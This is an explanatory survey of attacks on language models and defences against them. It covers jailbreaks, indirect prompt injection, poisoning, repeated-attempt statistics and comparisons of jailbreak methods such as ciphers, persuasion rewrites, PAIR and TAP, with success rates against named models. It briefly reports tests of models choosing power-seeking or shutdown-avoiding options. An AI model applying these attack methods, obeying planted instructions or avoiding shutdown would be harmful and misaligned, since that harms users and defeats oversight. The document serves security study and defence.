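# Attacks on AI systems, their misuse, and the defences that help as use grows

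## AI services, their attackers and the main kinds of threat

AI security deals with people who make AI systems behave against the wishes of those who build, run or use them, and with people who use properly working systems to cause harm. The systems that matter most at present are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the products that companies build around them. Some of the problems are familiar from ordinary computer security, but others arise from how language models work, so it helps to know how companies build and deploy them.

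### From training run to service

A language model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that contains a very broad range of information, some of which the developer would prefer nobody could extract.

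Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The developer trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The developer also rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as those for help in making a weapon (refusal training). Refusal training makes forbidden answers less likely but does not reliably remove the knowledge behind them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers can target these late adjustments to recover the underlying capabilities.

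An AI product consists of one or more models and the software around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other tools. Many systems also include a classifier, a component that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content.

Once the system is running, the model receives text from several sources. The operator, the company that runs the service (often not the one that trained the model), writes a system prompt with standing instructions about the job and its limits. The user adds a message, and the software may then add retrieved material such as web pages, search results, company documents and emails. All of it reaches the model as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which means a sentence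 inside a document can act as a command. They compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form that expects a name. Developers mark off the different parts of the text and train models to give some of them precedence, which helps, but nothing in the design enforces the boundary.

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The model produces text that names a tool and what to do with it, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as more text. This loop repeats until the task is finished, and each pass can bring in material that a stranger wrote.

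Developers give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. Through an application programming interface (API), customers send text to the developer's machines and get answers back. The weights stay on those machines, and the developer can log requests, filter them and close accounts. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and train them further, including in ways that remove the model's refusals. In both cases, many applications may rely on the same model, and Vassilev and colleagues note that its vulnerabilities can then affect all of them.

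### How NIST sorts attacks

The 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks on generative systems (which produce text, images or other content) by what the attacker wants, what the attacker can access, and when in the model's life the attack happens.

Attackers can have four goals. Three come from traditional security: to stop others from using the system (availability), to make it produce wrong or manipulated results (integrity), and to extract information that should stay private, such as a user's files or the model's weights (privacy). Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth for generative AI, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the owner's technical restrictions on what the system will produce.

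The taxonomy also distinguishes four kinds of access, and each suggests a different sort of attacker. Anyone with an account has query access and can type whatever they like. Someone who can edit a web page or send an email has resource control, since the model may later take in that material. People who can get their text into the collections developers train on have training data control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has model control, the ability to change the weights themselves, and customers of the fine-tuning services that some developers sell have it to a lesser degree.

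The main division by timing is between attacks at the training stage and attacks at the deployment stage. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows, from full knowledge of the weights ("white-box") to none ("black-box"). This distinction is less sharp than it looks, because an attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, where some such attacks also work.

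These dimensions vary independently, which is the main reason to keep them apart. A planted email might get an agent to leak a file, falsify a summary or waste hours on a pointless task, so one technique can serve three goals. Someone with a single goal, such as getting forbidden answers, could also choose between techniques, either looking for clever wording after the model's release or trying to slip a secret phrase into its training data years earlier.

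### Six kinds of threat

For most practical purposes six categories are enough, and they cut across the NIST scheme a little.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who needs only to be able to query the model. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, so the attacker does not have to find a new method for each request.

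Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection. They also describe a "direct" kind, which the user types in and which overlaps with jailbreaking. Limiting the term to the indirect kind is more useful, because the two kinds have different victims and call for different defences.

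In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. Sometimes this creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A supplier can also tamper with a model directly and pass it on to companies that build on it.

Attackers can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers also routinely and legitimately use distillation to make small models that are inexpensive to run from their own large ones. It becomes an attack when an outsider distils a model whose owner has forbidden it.

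Misuse means using a working AI system to harm others, whether or not the user had to bypass a safeguard. In an attack on availability, the attacker tries to make a service slow, costly or useless to everyone else.

### Attack and misuse

An attack is an attempt to make an AI system behave against the intentions of its developer, operator or user. Misuse is using such a system in a way that harms others. The two can overlap, but either can occur without the other.

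If a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings, this is misuse, and it is also an attack because the developer meant the model to refuse. If the fraudster instead asks for a polite letter from a bank and gets it without any trick, this is misuse but not an attack. NIST's category of misuse enablement covers only the first case. It leaves out a good deal of misuse, because a request can look innocent when the plan behind it is not, and even a model that always refuses what it should would still write the letter.

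Suppose an honest user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and hidden instructions in one message make the agent forward private documents to a stranger. This is an attack rather than misuse, even though the stranger has arguably used an AI system to harm someone, because misuse involves a working system, meaning one that does what its user asks. The fraudster's chatbot was working in this sense, but the agent no longer is. Closing the fraudster's account might do some good, whereas closing this user's account would punish the victim.

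The last case is a thief who steals an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer, and uses it to translate documents and debug a website. The model behaves as intended and its answers hurt nobody, but the customer is billed for the thief's use. Under these definitions, this is theft of a service, not an attack on the AI system or misuse of it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. If the thief used the key to write malicious software, that would be misuse, and the provider's records would link it to the customer whose key was stolen.

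### Five meanings of scale

Whether a threat "grows with scale" depends on what is growing. At least five things can grow, and they affect different parts of a system's exposure. Exposure here means the harm a system is open to, given how often people use it, what it can reach and how often its safeguards fail.

The simplest way growing use adds risk is through more queries. A safeguard with a very low, constant failure rate will still fail many times if the service handles enough of them.

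Running more identical copies of a model makes failures happen together, even if it doesn't raise the average failure rate. The copies share the same weights, so a message that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest. This makes each successful message an attacker finds more valuable than a trick used on a thousand employees, who differ from one another and have to be fooled one at a time.

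Tools and permissions determine how much harm a failure can do. A chatbot with no tools can produce bad text, but someone still has to act on it. If the same model has access to a mailbox and a command line, the same failure could send out files or run hostile code.

Greater capability makes a model more useful to a wrongdoer and can open new routes past its safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks that put a request into a code or a rare language that the model understands but its safety training never covered. A more capable model might also be better at recognising a trick. The evidence so far does not show that robustness (how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour under attack) simply rises or falls with capability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the NIST centre that tests AI systems, reports that thirteen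 leading models differed sharply in how often competitors hijacked them, and that these differences were not consistently related to capability.

Finally, attackers can gain more computing power. They can have one model write attacks, send these to the target, have another model judge the answers, and repeat the cycle without human effort. With more computing power, they can try more attacks and revise them more times, so a safeguard may fail more often this year than last even though it has not changed.

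### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence on these threats is reported as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets on which the attack works within a stated number of attempts. The two measures can give very different results for the same attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the competition that CAISI describes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack models of the 2025 generation. The most robust model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, against which 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded. But at least one attack on it succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%). When the organisers replayed 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against some model in the contest, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 35% figure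 matters most for an attacker who has plenty of time and needs only one success. An operator who wants to know how often a single hostile email will succeed might start from one of the other two figures, but would need to adjust it because the competitors could see the whole conversation they were attacking, which real attackers seldom can.

Comparisons between methods go wrong in the same way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published result in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had drawn 392 answers to each forbidden request and kept the most promising, while the older one had drawn only one. At 392 tries, a request that works once in a hundred times has a 98% chance of working at least once. The researchers also put 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a small open-weight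 model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak. Asking each one 50 times, with the randomness of the answers turned up, produced at least one success for 83% of them. The best specialised jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the judge, a person or more often another model, that decides whether each answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each yield to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Some of the requests may also not have been harmful to begin with, since the set of 160 included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

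Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the general point well: a measured rate depends on the model, the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and changing any of the last four changes the number while the model stays the same. A rate of zero needs the same scrutiny. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, on which a model produces nothing harmful, and calculates how far that should shift belief between two hypotheses, that the true harm rate is *p* or that it is half of *p*. If the prompts are roughly independent trials, the clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by

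((1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*))^520.

For a *p* of one in a hundred, this comes to nearly 14, which is fairly strong evidence. For one in a thousand, it is 1.3. For one in a hundred thousand, the clean result provides almost no evidence, though a service that answers millions of such requests would regularly have failures of that kind.

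## How exposure grows with use

The main reason to expect more failures as AI systems spread is a short argument about chance. It has three premises:

1. Some of the inputs that a model receives have a small chance of making it fail.
2. As use grows, the model receives more of these inputs.
3. Safeguards do not improve fast enough to make up for this.

If all three are true, failures that never appeared in testing will appear after release, even if nobody invents a new attack and the model gets no worse. The argument is sound but incomplete. Its simplest mathematical form overstates the danger in some ways and understates it in others, and safeguards have improved very quickly in some settings.

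### Where the small chance comes from

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. A model can therefore refuse the same question 999 times and then answer it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many responses to each of a large set of questions about dangerous substances. For many questions, including some that the model almost always refused, the chance of getting a harmful answer was above zero but under 1%.

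Changing the input makes a model's answers vary more. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, put 159 forbidden requests to several models with random superficial changes, such as odd capital letters. They succeeded on 0.6% of the requests when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet once in plain wording, and on 78% when they tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each. Repeating the plain wording 500 times at temperature zero helped very little, because the model kept giving much the same answer.

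A chance can also be too small to matter, or exactly zero. An agent with no email tool can't send an email, however many hostile instructions it reads.

### The formula for repeated attempts

Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

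1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is small, this probability is close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on the product *np*. If one query in a million causes a failure, a thousand queries produce at least one failure 0.1% of the time, a million do so 63% of the time, and three million do so 95% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that deployed models receive billions of queries a day. At one failure per million queries, each billion would produce about a thousand failures.

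The formula also shows how a failure can slip past a test. It stays hidden in *m* test queries and then appears among *n* real ones with probability

(1 − *p*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

For a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries and a million queries after release, this is about 90%.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption is usually true.

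### Two hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of computer use. In computer use, the model operates a desktop by viewing the screen and clicking. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, hid instructions in what the model would see and refined them over repeated attempts. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and had no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals.

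The 17.8% success rate is an average over goals that differ greatly in difficulty. If it applied equally to every goal, the formula with *p* = 0.178 and *n* = 200 would put the chance of 200 straight failures at about one in 10^17, and the attacker should have achieved every goal, which it did not. All the 200-attempt rates in this test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals and the attacker achieved 11. If each of the other three had had even a 2% chance of success per attempt, 200 independent attempts at any one of them would all have failed less than 2% of the time. The true chances per attempt were probably a good deal lower than 2%.

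When some targets are easier to break than others, the chance that repeated attempts succeed is always lower than the average success rate per attempt would suggest. If half of all targets yield every time and half never do, the chance of at least one success against a randomly chosen target is 50%, whether the attacker tries once or a million times. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, rises more slowly as *p* increases, so its average over unequal targets is lower than its value at the average *p*.

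The card gives figures for other conditions too. The table compares them with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and conditions | One attempt | 200 attempts, by the formula | 200 attempts, in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 9.7% | over 99.99% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 28.0% | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
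| Opus 4.5, with safeguards | 17.3% | over 99.99% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.6, older attacker, no safeguards | 0.29% | 44% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.5, older attacker, no safeguards | 0.71% | 76% | 28.6% |

The last two rows are for models without extended thinking, tested against a weaker version of Gray Swan's attacker. With extended thinking, neither model was compromised by that version. When Anthropic ran the stronger version on Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, 20.0% of single attempts succeeded. One attempt by the stronger version was therefore more likely to succeed than 200 by the weaker one, so *p* depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

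Another reason the attempts aren't independent is that the attacker learns. Its later attempts should be better than its first, which would push the 200-attempt rate above the formula's prediction. The actual rate was below the prediction, so something must outweigh the learning. Differences between goals are the most likely explanation, though an attacker that keeps refining one bad idea also makes fewer than 200 distinct attempts.

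These rates come from a deliberately harsh test. The attacker was tuned to Claude, the model could always find the planted text, and the scenarios were simple, so Anthropic expects lower rates in real use. If there were only 14 goals, 11 successes would fit a long-run rate from about 50% to 95%. In a separate coding test, Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts at each goal against Opus 4.6 and never succeeded, with or without safeguards.

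The design of a defence can also affect whether retries help. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences of Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, against an attacker with 100 tries at each of 100 forbidden requests. The first defence stopped 99.8% of single tries and the second stopped 95.6%, so single tries succeeded about twenty times as often against the second. That advantage disappeared over 100 tries, when the attacker got 12 requests past the first defence and 10 past the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

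The formula predicts about 18 losses for the first defence and 99 for the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each defence judges requests. The first has the model judge the request and answer it in a single, partly random response, so each retry produces a new verdict. The second uses a separate classifier, which normally gives the same text the same verdict every time. The classifier made mistakes more often, but it made them repeatedly on the same few requests.

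### Forecasting the worst query

A test of a thousand queries will rarely catch a one-in-a-million failure, but it can show how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both get refusals in a test might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

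From these they define several kinds of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, roughly the strength of the best jailbreak anyone has tried. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. The result can be high even when the worst-query risk is low, because many tiny probabilities add up.

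To forecast the worst of *n* queries, Jones and colleagues estimate the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. They turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, and they assume that it is the type called Gumbel. Far into the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a level *Q* is then close to a straight line, *aQ* + *b*, with *a* negative. For the level that one query in *n* exceeds,

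log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, and so *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

(The paper prints this last step with the sign of *b* reversed, which alters the constant below but not the exponent.) Since *Q* = −log(−log *p*), undoing the score gives

−log *p* = e^(−*Q*) = e^(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*).

Because *a* is negative, −log *p* shrinks as a power of *n*, and the worst query's chance of success grows.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly exposure can grow. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries succeeds one time in 10,000, so −log *p* is 9.21, where *p* is its probability of success. If −log *p* for the worst query falls as *n*^(−0.1), where *n* is the number of queries, it reaches 5.81 at 10,000 queries, which makes *p* about 0.003. At a million queries it reaches 3.67, and *p* is about 0.026. Someone who found the worst of those million queries and sent it 100 times would have a 92% chance of at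 least one success, although no query in the original test had a success rate above one in 10,000.

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) would give a particular harmful answer. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and extended it to between 10,000 and 90,000 queries.

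The Gumbel forecasts of the worst-query risk missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4. The Gumbel forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries missed by 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

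A factor of 50 is a large error for anyone deciding whether to release a model, though the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error was 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing such an answer.

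Ordinary instructions can also produce rare failures. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real job.

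The biggest limitation is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. The results for Gray Swan's stronger attacker show how far off a forecast based on the weaker one could be. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

### Best-of-N and its successors

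Hughes and colleagues had already fitted a curve to a related quantity, the share of requests that yield within *N* attempts. They called their method Best-of-N and found that this share, the attack success rate (ASR), roughly followed

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*).

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A curve through those two points has *b* ≈ 0.28 and would reach about 93% at a million attempts. If every request had been equally hard, a rate of 41% at 100 attempts would have meant practically 100% at 10,000. For text requests, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though they underestimated it for the models on which attacks succeeded most often. The models have long been superseded, but the shape of the curve still matters for estimating risk at large scale from a small test.

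Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer an explanation for the curve. Each request has its own chance of success, *θ*, and these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − *θ*)^*N* over that distribution gives the share of requests that still hold out after many attempts, which is approximately

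*CN*^(−*α*),

where *C* is a constant and *α* depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. If *α* is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts halve the share that holds out. With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a cruder method. They also found that a ranking of attacks can reverse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N started behind a rival and overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

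*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Its model has fewer nearly invulnerable requests than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent slowly rises with the number of attempts, *N*, and the number of requests that have not yet succeeded falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. This would fit the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that came out too low. Biroli fitted the model to up to 100 attempts on small open-weight models and used it to predict results at 10,000. Most of the experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker couldn't do on a closed service, but altering the spelling gave results with the same structure.

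Halder and colleagues reported a different departure, a switch to exponential growth at large *N*. Biroli attributes this to small sets of test requests. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request in a set, only that request's chance of success matters, so the simple formula applies again. The competing curves are similar at 1,000 or even 10,000 attempts, but they could be far apart at a billion, where nobody has tested them.

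### Whether added use is dangerous use

Most new users of a chatbot are not attackers, so doubling the number of users need not double the number of attacks. If a share *h* of *n* queries is hostile, the expected number of failures is

*n*[*h* · *p*(hostile) + (1 − *h*) · *p*(benign)].

When all the new users are honest, the number of hostile queries, *nh*, stays the same and only the second part grows. That part may be very small for a chatbot. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the company set them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. The hostile share is therefore probably well below 5%, unless the safeguards miss many hostile queries. For direct misuse, counting likely attackers makes more sense than counting queries.

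Honest use adds much more to exposure when the system is an agent. When an honest user's agent opens a web page with hidden instructions, the visit is an attempted attack, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything further. The number of attempts therefore grows as more honest users' agents visit such pages.

The cost of repeated attempts might stop an attacker who needs a billion of them, but it is unlikely to stop one who needs only a hundred. Hughes and colleagues ran 100 attempts on GPT-4o for $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

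The risk of detection is a better objection. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, and let each failed attempt lead the provider to close the account with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*],

however long the attacker is prepared to continue. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, this is about 17%. Without detection, it would be 100%. An attacker with ten accounts could raise it to 84%, if the provider failed to link them, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get a new account. It does nothing against people who run open-weight models on their own machines. It is also weak against planted instructions, because the accounts involved belong to the victims.

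### One weakness in every copy

Failures are not separate events when many agents run on the same weights, although most of the calculations so far treat them that way. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 warns that a single malicious text on a public page could compromise any agent that reads it.

Suppose 1% of hostile messages always fool a model and the other 99% never do. If 1,000 agents built on that model each receive a different message, the number fooled will usually be close to ten. If they all receive the same message, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are fooled and a 1% chance that all are, which could be disastrous.

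An attacker can also do better than the average by testing messages on a private account first. About 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding a message that works, which the attacker can then send to all 1,000 agents. The expected number of victims rises to nearly 1,000, even though the model and its 1% failure rate haven't changed.

Real copies differ somewhat in their system prompts and tools, and their answers are partly random. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. At that rate the attacker would succeed against about 200 of the 1,000 agents, still far more than ten. Different models share fewer weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found that few of the attacks they replayed on Opus 4.5 worked. An organisation that ran several models would be less likely to lose all its agents at once, but it would have more kinds of weakness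 to deal with.

Shared weights also help defenders, because a developer can fix a flaw in every hosted copy with one update. Downloaded copies keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

### Whether safeguards keep up

If use grows tenfold, a developer has to cut the failure rate per query to a tenth to keep the expected number of failures constant. Anthropic did better than that in its browser test. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 6.40% of attempts on Opus 4.5 and 0.29% on Opus 4.6, a 22-fold reduction. In computer use, the single-attempt success rate fell only from 28.0% to 17.8%, and the rate at which attackers succeeded within 200 attempts stayed at 78.6%. Added safeguards on Opus 4.6 cut the single-attempt rate in computer use by almost half, but the 200-attempt rate by only about a quarter.

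Growing use also gives developers a reason to loosen safeguards, since each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Anthropic's new safeguards for the browser raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the ones they replaced. With the new safeguards, the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%), up from one (0.26%), but this difference is too small to show that protection got worse.

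Later models have done better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and an attacker with more attempts or better methods might succeed more often.

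Comparing companies is harder, because neither OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 nor Google's on Gemini 3 showed how attack success rates change with repeated attempts, as VentureBeat noted after the release of Opus 4.6. Progress against one threat also doesn't guarantee progress against others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

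## Jailbreaks, or talking a model past its refusals

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks are plain text. The user might claim a professional reason for asking, set the request in a story, or put it into a code.

Getting an answer after a refusal is not always a jailbreak. Suppose a nurse asks which doses of two common drugs are dangerous together, and the model refuses but then answers when the nurse mentions their job. If the developer wants nurses to have this information, the refusal was the mistake. But a poisoner could type the same words, and the model has no other evidence of who is asking. Any policy that helps nurses will therefore also help some liars, and the developer's choice of what to allow partly determines what counts as a jailbreak.

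Prompt injection can use similar wording, but the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. A universal jailbreak is more serious than one that works on a single question, because a harmful project usually involves many questions, and someone who needs a new trick for each may give up.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks in 2023. Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that many later papers have exploited both.

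Jailbreaks work partly because a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to follow instructions, stay in a role and be useful, but also to refuse certain requests. These aims rarely conflict in everyday use. A jailbreak makes them conflict by framing a request so that refusing it would also mean failing to follow instructions or to help someone who seems to have a good reason. Training makes some answers more likely than others, but no fixed rule puts refusal first, so a strong enough tendency to help can outweigh the tendency to refuse.

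The other cause is that refusals generalise less widely than abilities. Refusal training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, so a model may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never included. More capable models understand more such forms. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not.

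The second gap looks easier to close, at least for known disguises, because developers can add disguised requests to the refusal training. Competing objectives are harder to deal with because novelists, fraud investigators and security testers use the same framings as attackers. A model trained to refuse more requests with those framings would also refuse many honest people.

### Fixed disguises and adaptive attacks

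With a fixed disguise, the attacker changes every request in the same way, such as by encoding it, splitting it up or placing it in a standard role-play template. The attacker needs no skill once someone has published the template, but developers can read it too.

In an adaptive attack, another model reads the target's refusal, reframes the request, and tries again, while a scoring model judges how close each reply comes to the goal. The attacking model is often an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Best-of-N also samples repeatedly, but it varies the request at random and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

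Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a large scale at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The June 2026 study attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, which ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malicious software and child exploitation. There were four kinds of attack:

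- six fixed disguises, which the study groups under the name H4RM3L;
- PAP, which rewrites the request once using a persuasion strategy, with no feedback from the target;
- PAIR, which refines a request over and over in response to refusals;
- TAP, which grows a tree of alternative rewrites and drops the weak branches.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
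| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP and TAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The comparison in the table slightly favours TAP over the fixed disguises, because a TAP attempt is a whole search and a disguise attempt is one message. But the six disguises together produced only 80 successes on Opus 4.8. Even if each came from a different request, the disguises would have worked on about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. Slightly more than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step of the search. PAP, which also gets only one message, did much better than the disguises.

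The successful jailbreaks mostly gave a plausible reason for asking. In the examples that Franco prints, Opus 4.8 helped when the request was framed as something like authorised security work. This fits the idea that jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives are harder to fix than those that use unfamiliar codes.

Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on leading models seems too strong. The study tested well-known disguises, and experts who build their own may do better. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, mostly from experienced testers, used ciphers. Some complex ones got between 52% and 92% of a small set of harmful biology exchanges past Anthropic's classifier. Those percentages count exchanges the classifier did not block, so they may include some that the model itself refused.

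### How the successes were judged

During each attack, a fast scoring model flagged answers that looked harmful. A panel of five models from five companies then read every flagged answer, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them called it harmful. The panel rejected many of the flagged answers. In PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, for example, it confirmed only 15.5% of them, so a study that relied on the scoring model alone would have reported a success rate more than six times as high.

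The judges differed widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful. Because Gemini rated so few harmful, an answer often needed all four other judges to meet the four-out-of-five rule. If all five judges must agree, the combined PAP and TAP rates fall to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

The panel never saw answers that the first scorer had missed, which would make the published rates too low. No person audited the results on a large scale, but Franco read a sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened with something like a refusal or a warning. Most of these still gave the substance of what was requested, for example by listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise, so a judge who read only the opening lines would have got them wrong.

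### A newer model that was easier to jailbreak

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst on the two attacks that all three faced. The difference was greatest for PAP, which succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

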